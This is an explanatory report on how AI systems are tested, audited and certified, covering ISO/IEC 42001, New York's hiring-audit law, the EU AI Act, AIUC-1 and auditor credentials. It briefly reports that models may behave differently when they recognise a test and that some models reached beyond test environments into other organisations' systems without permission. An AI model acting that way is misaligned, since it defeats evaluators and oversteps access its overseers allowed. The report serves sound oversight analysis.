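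For some models, then, the test of medical judgement partly measured how well they could fit their answers to a required format. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health, and two language models wrote their cases, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the five models they tested. Over all 17 cases, more natural messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. When they started from the original test's wording and removed its restrictions, some models improved and others got worse. These results make the 52% figure a poor estimate of what happens when somebody with asthma types a message at home, though they don't show that it was wrong for ChatGPT Health.

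Fraile Navarro and colleagues also note that models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A buyer who can't rely on test scores may look for a certified developer instead. The certifier DQS describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first management system standard for AI that offers certification. The standard covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and what the company does when something goes wrong.

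LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes how one certifier conducts the audit. The auditors talk to top managers about the business's goals, then look at how the company assesses the risks of its AI and why it chose its safeguards. They also compare its documents with the standard. In a second stage, they look for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* lists interviews, document reviews and system testing among the ways to collect this evidence. The second stage usually takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

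Once the company has dealt with any failings, it gets a certificate that lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years. They concentrate on the parts of the standard about running the system, measuring its performance and improving it, and check a sample of the safeguards. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says that a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the first audit and consists of document review and meetings. A company whose first audit lasted nine days would therefore have 15 days of audits in three years, before a full audit to renew the certificate.

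Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise patients, and one supplier has this certificate. The auditor may have confirmed that the supplier has a procedure for testing medical advice, that someone signed off the latest results and that staff recorded three complaints and followed them up, all without asking the chatbot a medical question. The standard sets no minimum score for the chatbot's answers, so the certificate doesn't show that its advice is safe, though the hospital might assume it does.

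The certificate might not cover the people who built the chatbot. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the "organisation" in the standard can be a single department of a larger organisation. If the supplier certified only its billing software team, the hospital could learn this from the scope statement, but not from a logo on the supplier's website.

Certifiers' advertising makes these mistakes more likely. A brochure from BSI (2025), a large certifier, tells companies that certification signals "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". However, a BSI infographic warns that the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

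The hospital can reasonably conclude that outsiders found a working system for managing AI risks in the part of the company that the certificate covers. Such a system should help the supplier notice and correct bad advice. The hospital also needs a test of the chatbot to learn how good its advice is, which is why the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence.

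### When the product changes after the test

A test of the chatbot would go out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model, and customers might not notice the change. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models in July 2026, including one that OpenAI offers under the name "chat-latest". OpenAI can put a different model behind that name at any time, so nobody who repeats the test next year can be sure of testing the same one.

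A developer can't assume that a new version of a model would pass a test just because the old one did. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gave 16 ChatGPT models 45 medical cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time, but newer models did no better overall than older ones.

The supplier can also alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. Hua and colleagues wrote four medical conversations that began with a vague message. In one, a person who thought they had food poisoning turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection. The researchers ran each conversation once with each model, then again with a short instruction to ask about urgent symptoms before giving advice.

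| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Model wrote a summary for the patient to read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

No patients took part and the numbers are small, but a few sentences of instructions clearly changed the models' behaviour. If a certificate names only the model, a supplier could pass the test with those instructions in place and later delete them to make the chatbot reply faster. Adding a tool can also make the test out of date, since a chatbot that can book appointments can make mistakes it couldn't make when it could only talk.

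An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, but it suits people better than models. If a developer updates its model every two months and the certifier tests it once a year, the results apply to the current model for only two months of the year. Shorter certification periods help but cost more, and the developer can still release a bad update the day after a test.

Another option is to test again after every significant change. Computers can do much of this testing cheaply, but the test has to be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 2% of people with emergencies to stay at home, and an update doubles the figure to 4%. In a test with 100 emergencies, we'd expect the mistakes to rise from two to four, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 emergencies, we'd expect them to rise from about 40 to 80, which is very unlikely to be chance.

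A developer can run 2,000 written cases overnight but can't recruit 2,000 people for every update. The Oxford study showed that written cases miss much of what goes wrong. A sensible compromise might be to run automated tests after every update and studies with real users less often, adding a user study whenever the developer changes how the chatbot talks to people. The certifier should also replace some of the automated questions each time, or the developer will gradually learn them.

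Continuous monitoring can find problems that neither kind of test covers. The developer or an outside monitor can read a sample of real conversations, count complaints and look for sudden changes. The doctors in Boston monitored every patient, which would be impossible for a service with millions of users. Conversations reveal only part of the harm. If a chatbot tells someone with appendicitis to rest, the record may end with the person saying thank you, and only the hospital will know what happened next. Monitoring finds a fault only after people have encountered it, so it can't replace a test before release.

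All three safeguards depend on someone having the power to act on bad news. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers provide for special audits between the regular ones and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, according to iTeh Standards.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer has to hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell job applicants that it uses the software.

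*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the auditor must compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women for an interview, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would still comply with this law, though it might break others.

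*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Employers usually rent the software, so neither they nor their auditors normally have direct access to its inner workings or training data. An employer may also pool its data with other employers that use the same product. The published ratio can then describe the product's average customer better than it describes the employer named on the report. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, also list the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

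In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

Most of the others may have been within the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule other judgements. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Two companies could use the same program and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the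 law, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few given that auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the products on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

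An employer with bad audit results has a reason to hide them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more. If half of all products fell below 0.8 and employers posted only the favourable audits, the public record would show no ratios below 0.8. So the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found on a voluntary leaderboard can also happen under a law that requires publication, if enforcement is weak.

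Enforcement was weak and depended on complaints, but applicants could hardly complain about software they hadn't been told about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city agency in charge. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. The Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

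The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement (*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). More inspections should make more audits public, since inspectors can ask an employer how it uses its software, which students checking websites can't do. But inspectors can only enforce the law as it stands, and an employer that posts its impact ratio on time complies with Local Law 144 even if the ratio is very poor.

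## What an AI certificate earns its holder

A New York employer that posts its bias audit earns the right to keep using its hiring software. Other AI credentials may open a market, protect a developer in court, attract customers and insurers, or improve a company's reputation.

In each case somebody has to honour the exchange. A regulator has to let the product go on sale, a judge has to accept the defence, or an insurer has to offer the policy. Bourdieu thought that a title needs a guarantor everyone recognises, usually the state. Governments back some AI certificates, while only private companies back others. Either kind of guarantor has more reason to be careful if it stands to lose something when a certificate is wrong.

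### Entry to the European market

Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a developer will need to complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system in Europe. It then signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. The mark is more like a licence than a voluntary certificate, since a high-risk system can't legally go on sale there without it.

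Often no outsider checks the declaration. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, and for most of them developers assess their own systems. Other systems may need to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring credit | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
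| Listed biometric uses, such as recognising faces at a distance | The developer if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its own staff test the software, write the technical file and sign the declaration, and the company enters the system in an EU database. ISO would call this first-party assessment. A careful customer can spot it because the CE mark lacks the identification number it would carry if a notified body had done the assessment.

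Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A maker of facial recognition software that follows the standards in full can also assess its own system instead of paying a notified body to do it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring this presumption, because that standard isn't harmonised under the Act.

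The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists delays to the harmonised standards and to national arrangements for assessment among its reasons for the change. The new dates in the table come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

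Cooley adds that if a type and model of AI system is lawfully on sale when the rules begin, its developer can keep selling it as long as the design stays materially the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without an assessment, while a similar tool launched two months later would need one. The older tool's developer would also have a reason to put off major improvements, since a significant design change would make the tool subject to the rules.

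The amendments also make clear that adding AI to a regulated product doesn't automatically require a notified body to examine it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For products with high-risk AI, manufacturers keep this option only if they also follow standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They can't use the option until those standards or specifications are published. In the meantime, notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess the AI, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

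A different arrangement covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which delegates the work to a notified body and can take the work back immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly, whereas Gujarat's reform paid auditors from a central pool. The EU arrangement will probably affect few systems, mostly biometric ones, because developers assess most other listed uses themselves.

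A developer may also decide that its system doesn't count as high-risk, even though it falls under a listed use, if the system poses no significant risk. A system that only does a narrow procedural task is one example. The Act requires the developer to record its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in the public database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Cooley reports that the EU's lawmakers kept it in simplified form. The database gives inspectors a list of exempted systems to check. New York employers similarly decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them, but inspectors there have no such list.

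### Protection in court

Some American proposals would give certified developers legal protection. The model for these is California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI systems. If someone later sued a developer over an injury or property damage, the developer could use the certificate in its defence.

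California did not enact the bill in 2025. Connecticut has got further, with its pilot scheme for verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire such an organisation, whether or not they wanted protection from lawsuits.

Strong legal protection, such as full immunity, would end the lawsuit. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is weaker, the court starts by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can still win by showing that it didn't. That can be difficult because the company usually holds the evidence. Despite its similar appearance, the EU's presumption of conformity concerns compliance with the AI Act and doesn't stop an injured person from suing.

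Who benefits from such a law depends on whether the certificate is accurate. Suppose a developer's system injures ten people a year, each loses $2 million, and half win in court. The developer pays $10 million in damages, and the injured people bear the other $10 million. Now suppose a certificate halves their chance of winning.

| | Injuries a year | Developer pays | Injured people bear |
|---|---|---|---|
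| No certificate | 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Certificate, system no safer | 10 | $5 million | $15 million |
| Certificate, system twice as safe | 5 | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

The developer would gladly pay $1 million a year for either certificate. The accurate certificate helps the people its system might injure, while the empty one leaves them worse off. Those people did not help choose the certifier, and many may never have been the developer's customers. Legislators writing such a law would therefore need to decide whether victims could sue a careless certifier and who would check certifiers' work.

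### AIUC-1 and the price of insurance

Private buyers and insurers can reward a certificate without a new law. This is the plan behind AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Underwriting means deciding which risks to insure and at what price.

AIUC-1 covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor examines the company's controls. Testers also try to make the agent misbehave, for example by getting it to leak a customer's data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, and the holder has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

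Frequent testing partly solves the problem of products that change after the test. If a developer updates its model every two months, the results of a yearly test are current for only two months of the year, and those of a test every three months would be current for about six. For the rest of the year, customers would be using a version that nobody had tested for the certificate.

An insurer could use certification results to set its prices. Suppose it sells $10 million of cover and believes an uncertified agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount, and a certified agent 1%. Its expected claims are $200,000 a year without the certificate and $100,000 with it, so it could offer a company with a certified agent an annual discount of up to $100,000. If certified agents are no safer than the others, the insurer has undercharged and loses money.

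A new certificate also needs customers who have heard of it. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' body, the AICPA, partnered with AIUC that October. The AICPA is responsible for SOC 2, the security report at the centre of the Delve dispute. The partners describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 could help AIUC-1 spread quickly, because a company could buy both from accountants it already uses. But if clients can still choose an accounting firm for its speed and price, the joint certification could have the same weaknesses as SOC 2.

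There is little public evidence that AIUC-1, or any other AI certificate, has changed its holder's sales, insurance premiums or success in winning contracts. Customer testimonials wouldn't settle the question, because a company that gets certified may also be hiring salespeople and improving its product. The best available comparison is from outside AI. Farronato and colleagues found that a licence badge made no significant difference on a home-repair website. Business software buyers may care more about credentials than people who need a painter do, especially if the buyers' lawyers insist on credentials.

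An online marketplace for AI agents could repeat that study with certificates. An insurer could compare its quotes for certified and uncertified companies with similar products, then check whether the certified ones made fewer claims.

### Too many marks for hospitals

In health care, several organisations have tried to create the certificate that everyone will demand. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, once promoted a nationwide network of laboratories that would test medical AI. By the end of 2025 the coalition had dropped the plan, according to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, and several separate programmes had appeared in its place. Some organisations had only announced plans to certify AI.

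URAC, which has accredited health-care organisations for 35 years, launched an accreditation programme in September 2025 for developers of medical AI and the hospitals that use it. American health care calls this accreditation, but in ISO's vocabulary it is closer to certification. URAC reviews how an organisation runs its AI programme, including its contracts, its data and what it tells people. Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC doesn't examine the tool's coding. A hospital therefore can't infer from URAC's mark that a particular product gives good advice.

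In the same month, the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, published a standard for AI that makes medical predictions. Its requirements include checking data, explaining results and testing a product before and during use. But developers declare their own compliance, and the association doesn't review their work or give them a badge. The standard also excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't help the hospital looking for a chatbot to advise patients.

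Fierce Healthcare described the uptake of both programmes as quick, but only about ten organisations had signed contracts to go through URAC's process, and the technology association didn't know how many developers were using its standard. Neither fact shows whether a mark helps its holder sell anything.

Griffin called the difficulty a "chicken and egg problem". Organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and regulators are unlikely to require something that few organisations have. Hospitals face the same difficulty when they buy AI systems. Suppose a mark costs a developer $60,000, and the developer wins a quarter of the contracts it bids for, at a profit of $100,000 each. Each hospital that insists on the mark is worth an average of $25,000 to a developer that has it. The mark is therefore worth buying only if at least three hospitals insist on it, since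 two would bring in $50,000 and three would bring in $75,000. But the first hospital to insist would have hardly any suppliers to choose from, so each hospital prefers to let others go first.

Competing marks make this harder. If six hospitals insist on a mark but split evenly among three, no mark is worth its price, whereas one mark required by all six would earn its holder $150,000. A hospital that accepts all three has more suppliers to choose from, but must read three rulebooks to learn what each mark means. Many hospitals won't read them, so a developer can choose whichever mark is easiest to get.

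Governments can end this stalemate by requiring a certificate. Health plans on the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges already need accreditation from a recognised body. Griffin said that more than 20 states had asked URAC about its AI programme, and that some were considering laws to promote accreditation. A legal requirement would guarantee URAC's customers a return on their fees even if nobody had shown that accredited AI was safer. Such a law would also fit Friedman's prediction that groups with a voluntary certificate will press for a compulsory one, although here the certifier would benefit as well as its customers.

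### Reputation and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

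Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises the text. Each company must have "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
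- "An independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, close to the one large companies use for their accounts. But the Accord leaves almost everything about the external audit unspecified. It doesn't define auditor independence, so a firm that gets most of its income from one developer might qualify. It sets no standard for judging the controls, no minimum access for the auditor and no schedule. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the company has no duty to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance services and so has an interest in the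 answer.

The Accord carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority will receive the reports or be able to impose sanctions. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start".

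The Accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
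| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments are still voluntary, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, but the minimum standards don't have to be in place until a month later. An auditor could agree a fee and a scope before knowing what the client's controls are supposed to achieve. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls the standards "internal". If each company writes its own, two companies could both pass their audits with very different levels of safety.

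Even a vague audit may be valuable to the company. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a favourable audit that raised the valuation by 0.01 per cent would add $200 million, more than 400 times the $450,000 price of a basic audit. Nobody has measured such an effect. The companies gained some of the reputational benefit at the signing ceremony, before any auditor had started work. Trump's adviser David Sacks announced the same day that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

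### What the guarantor stands to lose

These routes differ in how much a mistake would cost whoever vouches for the AI.

| Route | Who vouches for the AI | What they lose if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EU market, self-assessment | The developer | Fines, and the right to sell the product |
| EU market, third-party assessment | A notified body | Fines or its approval if it broke its duties, and possibly damages |
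| Protection in court | A private body with state approval | Possibly its approval, depending on the law |
| Insurance | The insurer that accepts the certificate | The cost of claims |
| Hospital purchasing | The owner of the mark | Reputation and future fees |
| White House Accord | The developer and the auditor it hires | Reputation, if the results become public |

Weil's argument for insurers is strong here, because an insurer pays for a covered accident even if nobody can prove that it was careless.

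The AI Act's fines may deter less than their size suggests. A developer or notified body that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the authorities have to discover the breach first, and a wrong certificate doesn't prove that there was one. In the breast implant case, the courts spent years disagreeing about whether TÜV Rheinland had done anything wrong. Suppose a notified body earns €100,000 by approving a doubtful system and has a 1 in 200 chance of a €15 million fine. Its expected fine is €75,000, so the approval is profitable. A higher chance of detection would change this more reliably than a larger maximum fine, which a small assessor might be unable to pay.

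Signatories to the Accord risk even less. A company that lied about its audit could face action under ordinary laws against misleading customers or investors, but one that hired a lenient auditor and described the result truthfully would not have broken any promise in the Accord.

The advantage of insurance depends on who pays the claims. A company that writes a standard may only arrange the policies, taking a commission while an insurer pays the claims. In the earlier example, suppose the premium for a certified agent is $150,000 and the arranger keeps $30,000 of it. If the certificate is wrong and the true risk is 2%, the insurer receives $120,000 and pays an average of $200,000 in claims, for an average loss of $80,000. The arranger still makes $30,000. If the arranger had to pay a fifth of every claim, it would expect to make $10,000 when the certificate was right and lose $10,000 when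 it was wrong. When a certificate comes with insurance, customers should therefore ask whether the certificate's promoters share the losses.

The customer should also read the exclusions. An insurer that covers data leaks but not discrimination has a financial reason to check how well an agent protects data, but not whether it treats job applicants fairly.

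## Who is qualified to certify AI?

An auditor that misjudges an AI system may lose only its reputation, whereas an insurer that does so has to pay claims. A new auditor has little reputation to lose. Customers therefore want evidence that an auditor is competent before they rely on its opinion, and the usual evidence is a credential for the auditor.

Desai objects that the White House Accord calls for outside auditors without saying who may serve as one. A developer could hire a firm to judge controls that the firm helped design, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and outside review of their work. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to check a company's controls and records. Desai argues that neither background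 automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells these audits and would probably gain from such rules, though that doesn't make Desai wrong about the gap. Schellman (2026) describes itself as the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. UKAS also lists it among the first seven certifiers in the British accreditation project for AI. If only accredited firms could audit the Accord's signatories, Schellman would have few competitors.

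Three schemes already credential AI's examiners, and two more are at the planning stage.

| Scheme | What applicants must show | Who can withdraw the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Skill in particular kinds of testing, a track record and sound finances | The AI Verify Foundation, at least by refusing the yearly renewal |
| ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers of AI management systems | Staff knowledge, independence from clients and insurance | The accreditation body |
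| AIUC-1 auditor accreditation | A satisfactory audit in front of an observer | Presumably AIUC |
| British AI assurance profession (planned) | Not yet decided | Nobody yet |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Knowledge of AI, auditing and ethics, plus independence | A new overseer of auditors |

### Singapore's accredited testers

The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's technology regulator, accredits firms that test generative AI applications. It named the first five on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

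AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes how the foundation chooses testers. A firm states which tests it offers, and the foundation checks its skill in those tests against published guidelines. The foundation also looks at the firm's finances, staffing and record, and at whether it is committed to doing business in Singapore, which has nothing to do with competence.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the regulator's chief executive stressed that accreditation covers only specific skills. A firm might be accredited to test a chatbot for harmful answers but not to test an agent that makes payments. The foundation also warns that an accredited firm's report does not guarantee that the system is safe or cover later changes to it.

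The foundation charges no fees, so it loses no income when it rejects an applicant. But it may have other reasons to be lenient. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore wants a global reputation for AI safety testing, and a programme with five accredited firms looks better than one with none. The foundation also offers to introduce the firms to customers, so it is promoting the companies it judges.

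Accreditation lasts a year. The foundation's pre-launch description of the programme covers renewal but not withdrawal during the year. If the foundation can't withdraw accreditation early, a firm caught inventing results in its second month could keep the mark for another ten months.

Singapore has also had to accredit testers before countries have agreed on what a good test is. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first of its kind. Until countries agree on a standard, an accredited firm has shown only that it tests well by Singapore's guidelines, and another country might expect something different.

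### Rules for ISO certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for certifiers of AI management systems, in July 2025. The final draft (ISO, 2025) bars a certifier from advising its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars the certifier from doing a client's internal audits under any name. The certifier may still teach public courses if it gives only general information that anyone can get.

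The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This gives it something to lose if it does its job badly. The insurance doesn't cover product liability, so it wouldn't pay out merely because a certified company's chatbot had hurt someone.

Auditors have to know about AI methods, the relevant law, and the client's industry and products. But the draft lets each certifier decide how much its auditors need to know. One certifier might insist on auditors who have trained language models, while another might accept people who have taken a short course. The accreditation body then needs its own experts to decide whether the second certifier's standard is good enough. UKAS has hired specialists and set up a technical committee for this purpose. In September 2025 UKAS was watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and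 India.

ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from a British accountants' institute, lists technical AI, auditing, ethics, law and knowledge of the client's industry among the skills certifiers need. One auditor is unlikely to have all of these, and the draft lets a certifier combine them in a team.

The earliest certifiers got their accreditation before these rules were final. According to Sensiba, an American accounting firm, ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, ten months before ISO published the standard for certifiers. A customer with an early certificate might want to ask whether the certifier has since had to meet the new rules.

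### AIUC-1 and its accounting firms

Firms become AIUC-1 auditors by carrying out an audit under observation. Sensiba received provisional accreditation during its observed audit and announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). An audit is a more realistic test than a written exam, though the firm, like an ISO certifier, knows it is being observed.

Schellman explains that AIUC tests the AI agent and issues the certificate, while the auditor only collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC also developed the standard, with outside partners, and seems to control who may audit against it. Under ISO's system, separate organisations do these jobs. Neither Schellman nor Sensiba mentions a body above AIUC that could intervene if AIUC became lenient, as UKAS can with an ISO certifier.

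Sensiba lists the other firms accredited for AIUC-1 as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Including Sensiba, at least four of the six are accounting firms. AIUC's division of labour makes this less worrying, since accountants don't have to know how to make an agent misbehave if AIUC's own testers do. But customers then depend on AIUC for the part of the examination that accountants are least able to check.

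### A British profession

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying people, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It decided to begin with people. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and would make the method harder to improve. Accreditation suited some services, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but firms' work varied too much for one general set of requirements.

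The British government planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills needed for each role, and a guide to the information that auditors need from clients. A professional certificate or register would come later, probably starting with auditors. The consortium had launched by June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), but the field still had no agreed list of skills and no professional body, so nobody could yet qualify under the scheme or be struck off.

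BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium. It had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and its *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* notes that BCS's recommendations appear throughout the roadmap. Like the trades that Friedman described, BCS is asking for rules in its own field. A voluntary code is far less restrictive than a licence, but BCS could gain members and fees if a register follows.

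### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose credentials for people and firms. Individuals would first earn a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. A firm would qualify by employing people with these credentials and controlling the quality of its work. People without a credential could still do limited technical jobs on an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics as auditors, because universities have many people with the right technical skills.

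Brundage and colleagues would put the auditing firms under an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of publicly traded companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their credentials, and it could pay more than a government agency to attract experts. Several governments might share the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. All this would need legislation, and until that passes, they expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to partly substitute for it.

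Strict independence rules could leave too few auditors. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and former employees may be unable to sell theirs quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit, but would only require other members of the team to disclose their shares. Someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor.

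It is also hard for an AI auditor to spread its income across enough clients. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would need at least seven clients to keep each one under 15%, and at least eleven to keep each under 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

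### Certificates for individuals

Some certificates for individual auditors are already sold. To earn PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*, a candidate must pass an exam, accept a code of ethics and have five years of work experience, two of them in AI management systems. The candidate must also have spent 300 hours, or about 37 working days, auditing such systems. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in late 2023, so nobody could have worked under it for two years before late 2025. Logging these hours shows that a candidate has taken part in audits, but not whether the audits found what was wrong.

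Other credentials test different things:

- BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* covers how to plan, lead and follow up an audit.
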